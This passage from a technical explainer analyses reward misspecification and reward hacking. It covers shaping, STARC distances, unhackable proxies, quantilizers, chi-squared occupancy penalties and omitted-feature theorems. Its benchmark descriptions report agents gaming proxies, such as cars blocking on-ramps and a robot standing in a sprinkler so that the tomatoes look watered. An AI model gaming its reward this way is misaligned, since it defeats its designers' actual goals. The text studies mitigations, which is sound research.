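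where the sum runs over all states and actions. Staying in the faulty state gives it a weight of 1, while a single visit at the start gives it a weight of only 1 − γ, or 0.01. A designer who knows that no policy can spend much time in the doubtful states can use this formula to get a much better bound than 2ε/(1−γ). But the designer has to know this about every available policy.

### Irreversible steps

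The reward bound already covers irreversible actions if the agent predicts their consequences correctly. Suppose a machine yields a reward of 0.9 at every step in normal use. Running it at full power yields 1.0 once but destroys it, and every later reward is 0. At γ = 0.99, normal use returns 90 and full power returns 1. An agent that knows all this would prefer full power only if the errors in its reward function added up to at least 89 over the run. This could be a single error of 89 when the machine is destroyed, or errors of about 0.9 at every later step. A reward function that is within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere can't cause this mistake.

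But suppose the agent has the correct reward function and wrongly believes that the machine survives full power. It chooses full power, expecting 1.0 at every step and a return of 100, but receives 1.0 once and nothing after that. The reward error is zero, so 2ε/(1−γ) is also zero, yet the agent loses 89. Only the transition term of the simulation lemma covers this loss. Because ε_T is the worst-case error over all states and actions, it is 2, its highest possible value, even if the agent's model is correct everywhere else.

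An agent that learns from experience may have to make such a mistake to learn that it is one. Kearns and Singh note that an agent judged by its average reward can recover from "youthful mistakes", because a few bad early steps hardly affect a long average. Their main analysis assumes that a policy's long-run average doesn't depend on where it starts, which rules out permanent damage. With discounting, early losses can't be made up, so they guarantee only that the agent will eventually find a policy nearly optimal from the state it is then in. An agent that has destroyed its machine meets this standard whatever it does, because the best return still available is zero.

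## Comparing reward functions by how they rank policies

If the true and proxy rewards are close at every step, an agent can't lose much true reward by maximizing the proxy. But the size of the difference is a poor measure of how differently two reward functions rank policies. They can differ greatly and still rank all policies in the same order, or differ slightly and rank them in reverse order.

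### Large differences that change nothing

Suppose a robot starts in room A or room B with equal probability, and at each step it stays or moves to the other room. The true reward is 1 for every step that ends in B and 0 for every step that ends in A, and γ = 0.5. The best policy is to go to B and stay there, for a return of 2. The worst is to go to A and stay there, for a return of 0.

Potential-based shaping assigns each room a number, its potential Φ, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every step from s to s′. Over a whole run, the potential added when the robot enters a room cancels the potential subtracted at the next step. Only the potential of the starting room remains, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. With potentials of 0 for A and 100 for B, the reward for moving from B to A falls from 0 to −100, but every return falls by 50 and the ranking of policies stays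 the same. The bound from uniform reward error would allow a loss of 400, although no two policies' returns differ by more than 2.

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied how shaping can guide learning with extra rewards without changing which policy is best. They also proved that any change to the rewards, apart from potential-based shaping and positive rescaling, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment. They traced some well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential. For example, a bonus of 3 for moving from room A to room B, with no matching penalty for leaving B, makes it best to shuttle between the rooms, which returns 4 on average, compared with 3.5 for staying in B.

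Small differences can be just as misleading. If the true reward for ending in B is 0.01 and the proxy reward is −0.01, the two never differ by more than 0.02. But the proxy reverses the whole ranking, so an agent that maximizes it goes to A and stays there. The agent loses only 0.02, which is within the uniform bound but is all the value it could have gained.

### STARC distances

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that ignore shaping and scale. A STARC distance takes three steps to compute:

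- Replace each reward function with a standard version, so that reward functions that differ only by shaping become identical. This step also averages the reward for each action over the possible next states.
- Divide each standard version by its overall size.
- Measure the distance between the results.

One way to do the first step is to pick any fixed policy and work out its expected return W(s) from each state s onward. The standard version of a reward R is then

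c(R)(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) − W(s) + γW(s′) ],

where the average is over the next state s′. For the other two steps, we can use the sum of absolute values as the size and the sum of absolute differences as the distance, which then runs from 0 to 2.

Suppose a proxy gives a reward of 1 for moving from A to B and 0 for every other step, and the fixed policy stays or moves at random. Under the true reward, W is 1 in both rooms, so the standard version of the true reward is −0.5 for each step that ends in A and 0.5 for each step that ends in B. The absolute values for the four possible steps add up to 2, so dividing by 2 gives −0.25 and 0.25.

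Under the proxy, W is 0.75 in A and 0.25 in B. The standard version is −0.375 for staying in A, 0.375 for moving to B, 0.125 for moving back to A and −0.125 for staying in B. The absolute values of these four numbers already add up to 1. They differ from the true reward's values by 0.125, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.375, so the distance is 1.

The table gives the same calculation for other proxies. The last column shows how much true return the robot loses by maximizing each one exactly.

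| Reward function | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B | Largest difference from true reward | STARC distance | True return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 51 | −100 | −49 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays for staying in B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Pays for entering B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward negated | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

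### What the distance guarantees

Skalse and colleagues proved an upper and a lower bound on the loss. Let d be the STARC distance between the true and proxy rewards, and let the range be the gap between the highest and lowest true returns of any policy. If a policy π₂ has at least as high a proxy return as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ K · range · d,

where K depends on the environment and the version of the distance, but not on the rewards. This covers the case where π₁ is the best policy and π₂ is the one that maximizes the proxy. The proof is the 2ε argument again. Standardizing a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, and a small distance between the standard versions means that their returns are close for every policy. Converting back to the original scale brings in the range.

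The lower bound guarantees that some pair of policies, with π₂ again at least as good as π₁ by the proxy, has a true loss of at least k · range · d, for another positive constant k. In the two-room case with the reward for entering B, the worst such loss is 1.5, or 75% of the range. Here π₁ goes to B and stays there, for a true return of 2, while π₂ chooses at random at the start between shuttling forever and settling in A, for a true return of 0.5. Both have a proxy return of 0.5.

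Because both bounds hold, Skalse and colleagues call the distance tight. A small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss relative to the range, and any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors. This tightness is weaker than that of the 2ε bound, which some examples reach exactly. The constants can be large, and the lower bound concerns the worst pair of policies, which an optimizer may never encounter. For instance, the reward for staying in B has a distance of 0.67, but fully maximizing it loses nothing. It wrongly scores shuttling and settling in A equally, although shuttling is worth 1 more.

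EPIC, an earlier distance that Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, also removes shaping. It then measures how well the two rewards correlate across transitions, drawing the states before and after each transition independently. Researchers can therefore compare rewards without knowing the environment, but rewards for impossible transitions affect the distance. Skalse and colleagues found two faults in EPIC's guarantees. Its upper bound on regret grows with the size of the true reward's values instead of the range of returns. In the two-room case, shaping makes those values as large as 100 while the range stays at 2. EPIC also has no lower bound on regret, since two rewards can be a positive EPIC distance apart and still rank policies identically in every environment.

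Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a STARC distance with the same kind of norm. Estimating a STARC distance is harder in a larger environment. In a simulated robot-arm task, they estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the real distance is zero. Sampling noise probably inflated the estimates, because the calculation sums absolute values. The estimates still put five reward functions in the expected order, with the negated reward farthest away at 1.71.

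### Proxies that never reverse a ranking

A designer might want a simpler reward function that leaves out some distinctions but never reverses the ranking of two policies. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions unhackable if switching from one policy to another never raises the return under one function while lowering it under the other. Ties are allowed, so a reward function that scores every policy equally is trivially unhackable with any other.

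The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and bedroom and 0 to the kitchen never reverses the ranking of two sets of rooms. A proxy that assigns value only to the attic can reverse a ranking, because it scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more.

Even the first proxy ranks a worse policy higher once the robot can choose at random what to clean. Cleaning the attic and kitchen for certain has a true value of 2 and a proxy value of 1. Cleaning the attic and bedroom with probability 0.9, and cleaning nothing otherwise, has a true value and a proxy value of 1.8.

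Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains an open set, two reward functions that are unhackable on it must rank all its policies identically, unless one of them scores all those policies equally. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in action probabilities.

A policy's return is a weighted sum of its occupancy measure, with the rewards as weights, so each reward function has a direction of change in the occupancy measure that raises its return fastest. If the true and proxy directions differ, scaling both to the same length and subtracting the proxy direction from the true one gives a direction that raises the true return and lowers the proxy return. If the set of policies is open, there is room for a small step in that direction, and the two reward functions rank the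 policies before and after the step in opposite orders.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets. But it doesn't imply that the reversals are large. A proxy reward within 0.001 of the true reward at every step is usually hackable, yet maximizing it loses at most 0.002/(1−γ) in true return. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts cases where the true return is high and the proxy return is low, which an optimizer is unlikely to find. They also note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice.

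### Finite sets of policies

The result is different for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues stated that some unhackable proxy then always ranks policies differently from the true reward without scoring them all equally. Gradually changing the true reward into its negative produces such a proxy. Two policies must tie before their ranking reverses, and the reward function at the first new tie is the proxy.

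*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies in order along the line, in reverse order, or all equally, so the first tie makes all policies tie at once. The occupancy measures of just two policies always lie on one line.

The theorem guarantees very little simplification. Skalse and colleagues analyzed the four deterministic policies of a process with the same moves, starting probabilities and discount factor as the two-room example. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. In each of the 12, only one pair of policies can be made to tie without making all four tie.

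### Learned models of the environment

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis to agents that know the reward but plan with a learned model of the environment. The learned model is exploitable if some policy has a higher return than another in the model but a lower return in the real environment. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every learned model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly or they all have equal returns in either the model or the real environment.

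The earlier proof doesn't apply here because returns aren't linear in the transition probabilities. The new proof uses how the two returns respond to small changes in the policy. If some change raises one return and lowers the other, the two reward functions rank the policies before and after it in opposite orders. If no change does so anywhere in the open set, the formula for returns forces the two rankings to agree on all policies.

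For finite sets of policies, there is no general guarantee that an unexploitable but different model exists. In the counterexample, one policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and a third falls in between wherever the actions lead. Every possible model ranks these three policies correctly, so the lack of a different ranking is harmless.

The paper also gives a positive result for large sets of policies, if small reversals are acceptable. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. The model and the environment can't rank any two policies in opposite ways by more than ε each, as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

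H = ½ · [ 1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ) ].

This follows from Lobel and Parr's exact bound on the error in a policy's return. If two policies' true returns differ by more than ε, and the model's estimates differ by more than ε in the opposite direction, at least one estimate must be off by more than ε. For ε = 1 and a model error of δ = 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires δ = 0.01%, so planning about ten times as far requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

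### Why true return can rise and then fall

Karwowski and colleagues use the same geometry to explain why optimizing a proxy often helps at first and then does harm. The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a shape with flat faces, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. The true and proxy rewards are directions within this shape, and any STARC distance is equivalent to the angle between them up to constant factors.

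If the angle is less than 90°, an optimizer that starts inside the shape and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest will at first raise the true return too. But it eventually reaches a face and has to continue along it, and the new direction may lower the true return while still raising the proxy return. Each later change of direction brings the same risk. The proxy return also rises more slowly per unit of distance as the path continues, and Karwowski and colleagues show that this makes a fall in true return more likely the longer optimization continues.

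The two-room case with the reward for entering B shows this in full. The angle between the true and proxy rewards is 66°.

| Stage of optimization | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Random policy at the start | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Path reaches the boundary | 0.875 | 1.25 |
| Proxy maximized, robot shuttles | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The optimizer gains a quarter of a unit of true return and then loses it all, finishing no better than the random policy.

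To see how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated random environments, including grids, trees and a walk along a cliff edge. They drew pairs of random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended in the other to make proxies increasingly far from it. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens with proxies that people design or train.

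### When to stop

If the angle between the true and proxy rewards is known to be at most θ, an optimizer can stop before the true return starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues proved that a change of policy is certain not to lower the true return exactly when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance between occupancy measures) ≥ sin θ · S,

where S is the gain per unit of distance when moving straight in the proxy's direction. The optimizer should stop at the first step that fails this test. If the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, as is true of steepest ascent, this is also the stopping point with the best worst-case true return among the policies on the path.

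In the example, the gain per unit of distance falls to 49% of S when the path reaches the boundary. This is below 91% of S, the threshold given by the sine of 66°, so the optimizer stops there and keeps the true return of 1.25.

The rule can also stop too early, because it allows for every true reward within the angle θ. The reward for staying in B is at an angle of 37° to the true reward. The optimizer reaches the boundary at a true return of 1.75, where the gain again falls to 49% of S. This is below sin 37° ≈ 0.60, so the optimizer stops, although continuing would have raised the true return to 2.

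Early stopping prevented the fall in true return in all of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, but it also lost some true return, with average losses ranging from about 10% in random environments to 44% in the cliff environment. The losses tended to be smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. In some runs, stopping early gave a higher true return than full optimization.

The method also requires occupancy measures, which are hard to estimate in large environments, and a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the limit is too low, the method can fail to give any protection. For example, a designer who believed that the reward for entering B was within 29° of the true reward would let the optimizer continue past the boundary and lose the whole gain. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from expert judgements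 of the true reward. These estimates must hold for every policy the agent could adopt, which is much harder to achieve than a high correlation under one reference policy.

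## Error that is small only on average: limiting the move away from the data

Designers usually check a learned proxy on a sample of outputs, which gives its average error on outputs of that kind. Let ε_avg be the average of |U(x) − V(x)| when the reference policy π₀ produces the outputs x.

A small ε_avg does not limit the loss if the optimizer can choose any option. Suppose the proxy scores two options at 1, but only the best option is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. If the worthless option appears 1% of the time under π₀ and the proxy is right about everything else, the average error is only 0.01. The optimizer may still pick the worthless option and lose the full range of utility.

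The rarer an option is, the larger its error can be without adding more to the average. An error of 10,000 on an option with a probability of one in a million also adds only 0.01 to the average. If π₀ never produces an option, the proxy's error on that option doesn't affect the average at all.

### Capping the increase in probability

We can repair the guarantee by limiting how much more likely any option becomes. Let π* be the policy with the highest expected true utility and π the policy that the optimizer chooses. Suppose neither makes any option more than C times as likely as π₀ does. The average absolute error under π is then at most C times the average under π₀:

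Σ π(x) · |U(x) − V(x)| ≤ C · Σ π₀(x) · |U(x) − V(x)| = C · ε_avg.

The same holds for π*, so the proof of the 2ε bound applies to these two policies with C · ε_avg in place of ε, and the regret is at most 2C · ε_avg. With an average error of 0.01 and C = 10, the regret is at most 0.2.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary here. Under both policies, the probability of an option x lies between 0 and C · π₀(x), so the two probabilities differ by at most C · π₀(x). The error at x can distort the comparison between the policies by at most C · π₀(x) · |U(x) − V(x)|. Summing over all options gives a regret of at most C · ε_avg. The opening example reaches this limit if the best option also appears at least 1% of the time. Always choosing the worthless option raises its probability by a factor of 100, so C = 100, and multiplying by ε_avg = 0.01 gives the full loss of 1.

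The cap must cover both the chosen policy and the best one. If π₀ produces the best output once in a million tries, a policy that always returns it requires C = 1,000,000. A designer can set a lower cap and maximize the proxy within it, but the bound then limits the loss only relative to the best policy within the cap.

The same argument works for an agent that acts repeatedly, with occupancy measures in place of option probabilities. If the return is a discounted sum of rewards, the bound is C · ε_avg/(1−γ).

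### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilization, a method that enforces such a cap. In MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected proxy utility, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution could, for example, weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

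Every action above the cut-off becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every action below it becomes impossible. So C = 1/q, and any expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks from the top 1% and multiplies the expected harm by at most 100. If one action in a million is catastrophic under the base distribution, the quantilizer takes a catastrophic action with probability at most 1 in 10,000, while a maximizer might take one every time.

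Designers can use this guarantee without knowing which actions are dangerous. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can tell whether any particular apple is good.

Quantilization also gives the highest expected proxy score of any method with this guarantee. The hidden cost might fall entirely on one action, so a method that limits every possible cost to 1/q times its base value can't raise any action's probability by more than a factor of 1/q. A quantilizer gets the highest proxy score within that limit by giving the top-scoring action as much probability as allowed, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one.

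In Wahi's five-output example, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 returns c 80% of the time, d 17.5% and e 2.5%. Its expected true utility is 0.79, compared with peaks of 0.68 for best-of-N and about 0.67 for training with a KL penalty. With q = 0.01, it returns only d and e, and expected true utility falls to 0.25, below the starting value of 0.31. The guarantee still holds but is too weak to help, because the proxy overrates outputs by 0.023 on average under the reference policy, which at this q allows an average overestimate of up to 2.3. The actual average overestimate is 0.71.

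The choice of q therefore matters a great deal. *Embedded Agency* lists as open questions how to estimate the expected error and how to choose an acceptable level of risk.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines the case where overestimates and underestimates can cancel in the average. If the proxy overrates options by k on average and never underrates any, a quantilizer's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q. If the proxy may also underrate options by up to c, the guarantee falls by a further c(1/q − 1). With q = 0.01 and c = 0.01, this reduction is 0.99, because slight underrating of common options can offset severe overrating of rare ones in the average. If the underrating has no limit, only imitating the base distribution has any guarantee. Measuring the average absolute error avoids this problem.

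Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. Agents that maximized the proxy leaned over and fell. Quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than maximizers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including a pinball game that was the only task in which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers learned from a limited number of demonstrations and only approximated the intended distribution, so they could fall short of the guarantee.

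MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. Quantilizing over whole policies limits the factor to 10. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for doing this in a Markov decision process, whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

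Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low utility. Large hidden costs and benefits may cancel out under the base distribution, but quantilization can multiply the costs without multiplying the benefits.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

A cap on every probability ratio is strict, since one unusual action can violate it. Laidlaw and colleagues instead use the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratios. If d_π and d₀ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the reference policy, then

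χ² = Σ d_π(s, a) · [d_π(s, a)/d₀(s, a) − 1] = Σ [d_π(s, a) − d₀(s, a)]²/d₀(s, a).

If no ratio exceeds C, χ² is at most C − 1. If the new policy visits a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits, χ² is infinite.

For a proxy whose correlation r with the true reward is positive under the reference policy, they proved that any policy with a finite χ² satisfies

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ].

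Each gain is the increase in average reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy.

The proof rescales the true reward to Z and the proxy to Ẑ, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The averages of Z and Ẑ under the new policy are then the two gains.

- Consider the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, W = Ẑ − rZ. Under the reference policy its mean is 0 and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r².
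- Because the mean of W is 0 under the reference policy, its average under the new policy equals Σ (d_π − d₀) · W.
- We can write each term of this sum as (√d₀ · W) times ((d_π − d₀)/√d₀). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Here those sums are 1 − r² and χ², so the average of W is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²).
- The average of W is also the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. Rearranging gives the theorem.

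Suppose r = 0.9 and the proxy gain is 2 standard deviations. At χ² = 9, the penalty is √(0.19 × 9) ≈ 1.31, so the true gain is at least (2 − 1.31)/0.9 ≈ 0.77 standard deviations. At χ² = 25, the penalty is about 2.18 and the lower bound is −0.20. The true reward may still have improved, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The bound reaches zero at χ² ≈ 21.

The proxy gain can't exceed √χ², so the largest true gain the theorem can guarantee is 0.63 · √χ² at r = 0.9 and 0.27 · √χ² at r = 0.5. Despite the factor 1/r, this maximum is lower for the less correlated proxy.

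The guaranteed gain is positive when the proxy gain divided by √χ² exceeds √(1 − r²). The largest possible value of this ratio is 1, and if r is the cosine of an angle, √(1 − r²) is its sine. This is Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule with a different measure of distance, but the correlation has to hold only under the reference policy, where designers can estimate it from a sample of judgements.

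In the five-output example, r is 0.93. For the quantilizer with q = 0.2, χ² is 4 and the proxy gain is 1.60 standard deviations, so the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.32 in true utility, and the actual gain is 0.48. For a policy that always returns e, χ² is 199 and the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

The theorem's lower bound can also be too low to be useful. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed cases in which some policy improves both rewards without visiting anything new, yet the lower bound is not positive for any policy. Maximizing the lower bound would then not favor any policy over the reference policy.

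### Tests on reward-hacking benchmarks

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments in which maximizing the proxy is known to backfire:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward depends on commute times. Self-driving cars that maximize the proxy block the on-ramps so that highway traffic moves freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns.
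- In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In language model training, a small reward model serves as the proxy for a larger one.
- In a small gridworld, a robot has to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.

The reference policies included a standard model of human driving and a language model before reinforcement learning. The researchers trained each kind of policy five times. The table shows the median true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

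| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

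Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its reference policy. With the chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures, policies improved on the reference in all five environments and did better in each than with the usual KL penalty on actions.

The glucose results show why it matters whether the penalty applies to actions or to occupancy measures. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step barely differs from the reference policy in its actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy measures includes this change. The distinction disappears for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because its action doesn't affect any later state. Chi-squared divergence also penalizes large increases in rare behaviour more heavily than KL does, which matters most when errors are heavy-tailed.

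These results are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty based on the true reward it led to. Designers who could measure the true reward that easily would have less need for a proxy.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, removed this step. They considered every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and trained the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In standard deviations, their bound is

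true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

This bound is sharper because part of the shift in behaviour raises the proxy reward, and the correlation fixes that part's effect on the true reward. Only the rest of the shift can do unexpected harm. With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 2, the guaranteed true gain at χ² = 9 rises from 0.77 to 0.83. At χ² = 25, both bounds give about −0.20. The sharper bound guarantees larger improvements, but both reach zero at the same χ², so the policy can't move any farther before it loses the guarantee of improvement.

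On the same five benchmarks, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case rewards than the earlier method's policies, and competitive true rewards. The earlier method estimates χ² with a neural network that learns to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's. Liu and colleagues found that the original training schedule gave this network too few updates, so policies still visited states and actions that the reference policy never visited, where the theorem provides no guarantee. Training the network longer greatly reduced such visits.

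Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case reward. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. This method doesn't require the true reward, but it doesn't show that the actual correlation is as high as the chosen r.

### The cost of staying close

Limiting the move away from the reference policy also limits how much good the optimizer can do. If the reference policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 solves it at most once in 10,000. The chi-squared limit similarly caps the true gain, like the proxy gain, at √χ² standard deviations. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online essay, argues on these grounds that quantilizing adds little to a model trained to imitate people. Any capability it does add also makes the model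 more dangerous. Picking from the top 1% also takes about 100 samples for each answer.

The benchmark results partly support this objection. The policy with the chi-squared penalty achieved only 11% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the pandemic simulator, but about 85% in the traffic and glucose simulators. A mediocre reference policy may therefore be enough if it sometimes behaves well and the proxy scores that behavior higher. A commenter on the essay replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers, not safer than the imitation model itself. On this view, they suit tasks where the base distribution is safe and success doesn't require very strong selection.

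Designers can also collect new data as the policy improves. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the reference policy for comparison instead of as a limit. They train a policy on the proxy, then use preferences between its runs and the reference policy's runs to correct the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high. They then repeat the process with the corrected proxy.

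In the traffic, pandemic, glucose and gridworld environments, the resulting policies outperformed both the reference policies and policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. The method still worked well when the reference policy was randomly initialized. The new judgements cover behaviour that the optimizer chooses, so C in the bound can be much smaller relative to the new data than to the old.

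The preferences in these experiments came from the simulators' true reward functions, so they may have been more reliable than human judgements would be. In the glucose simulator, training for longer on the corrected proxy eventually made the policy worse. The method also has to run a policy that exploits the proxy before it can correct the error. This is harmless in a simulator, but in the real world the first such run could cause irreversible damage.

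## Proxies that leave out something valuable

The results so far make assumptions about the size of the proxy's error, or about the proxy's angle to the true reward or correlation with it. But designers may know only that the proxy leaves something out. For instance, a school that rewards teachers for test scores may ignore curiosity because it is hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to the omitted features when an optimizer maximizes such a proxy.

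In their model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that people value. True utility V rises with every feature. The proxy U rises with each feature it includes and does not depend on the rest. Each feature has a lower bound. A state is feasible only if its cost, which rises with every feature, stays within a fixed limit. An optimizer that has reached this limit can therefore raise one feature only by lowering another. The optimizer may take any path through the feasible states, as long as U approaches its maximum.

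Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content. It has four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value, V, is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. If no feature can fall below 0, maximizing this proxy brings those two to about 7.1 each and the others to 0, so V is about 14.1. In the best state, every feature is 5 and V is 20. In their simulation, V rose at first and then fell below its starting level. The same happened when the proxy used any other pair of features.

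### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

Suppose the optimizer settles on a state that maximizes U, and some omitted feature is still above its lower bound.

- Lower that feature slightly. The proxy score stays the same and the cost falls.
- Use the saving to raise a feature that the proxy includes. A small enough increase keeps the state feasible, because the cost function is continuous.
- The proxy score is now higher, so the original state didn't maximize U after all.

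Every omitted feature must therefore end at its lower bound. This proof doesn't depend on V, so it doesn't show whether the final state is good or bad.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can fall below 0, and feasible states satisfy

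2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

The best state has x = y = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32, with a true utility of 6.64. Maximizing happiness alone leads to y = 0 and x = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25, so true utility is also 4.25 and the regret is 2.40.

The table shows one path from a starting point of (3, 3), where the optimizer still has some unused resources.

| Stage | Happiness (proxy U) | Beauty (omitted) | True utility V |
|---|---|---|---|
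| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| No unused resources left | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty gone | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Two units gone | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| Highest proxy score | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Giving up the first unit of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness, and giving up the last adds only 0.08. An optimizer that starts at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4, reaches the same final state but gains 0.25 in true utility.

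The 2ε bound still applies. The error U − V equals −y, which runs from −4.25 to 0. Adding 2.12 to every proxy score centers the errors around zero, so ε is 2.12 and the bound is 4.25. An omitted feature can cause a large loss only if its contribution to true utility can vary widely.

### When the loss has no limit

If beauty could fall as low as −10, maximizing happiness would reduce true utility to about −5.7. Happiness can never exceed log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32, so lowering beauty's minimum by another unit lowers the resulting true utility by almost a full unit.

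Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem identifies when this happens. Their condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for every u, the states that satisfy the cost constraint and have a true utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, moving far enough in any direction either violates the cost constraint or lowers true utility below u. These states need not satisfy the features' lower bounds.

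Suppose Compactness holds and a proxy omits at least one feature. For any level u, optimizing the proxy leaves true utility at or below u if the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough. The proof extends the earlier argument. Compactness guarantees that, among the feasible states with a true utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy score. If an omitted feature can fall further, the optimizer can lower it, raise an included feature and beat that score. The state that maximizes the proxy therefore has a true utility below u.

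Compactness typically holds when features have diminishing returns per unit of cost. It fails in an example from Neth, where the cost constraint is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Trading a unit of x for a unit of y doubles its value, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes true utility, whatever the lower bounds are. But if the proxy were x, each trade would lose a unit of true utility and the loss would again have no limit, so the failure of Compactness does not make every incomplete proxy harmless.

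### Two conditions based on balance

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it holds in the happiness example, even though optimizing the proxy from (2, 2) improves the outcome. The harm is limited because beauty can't fall below 0. The theorem shows only that the proxy would be disastrous if an omitted feature could fall far enough.

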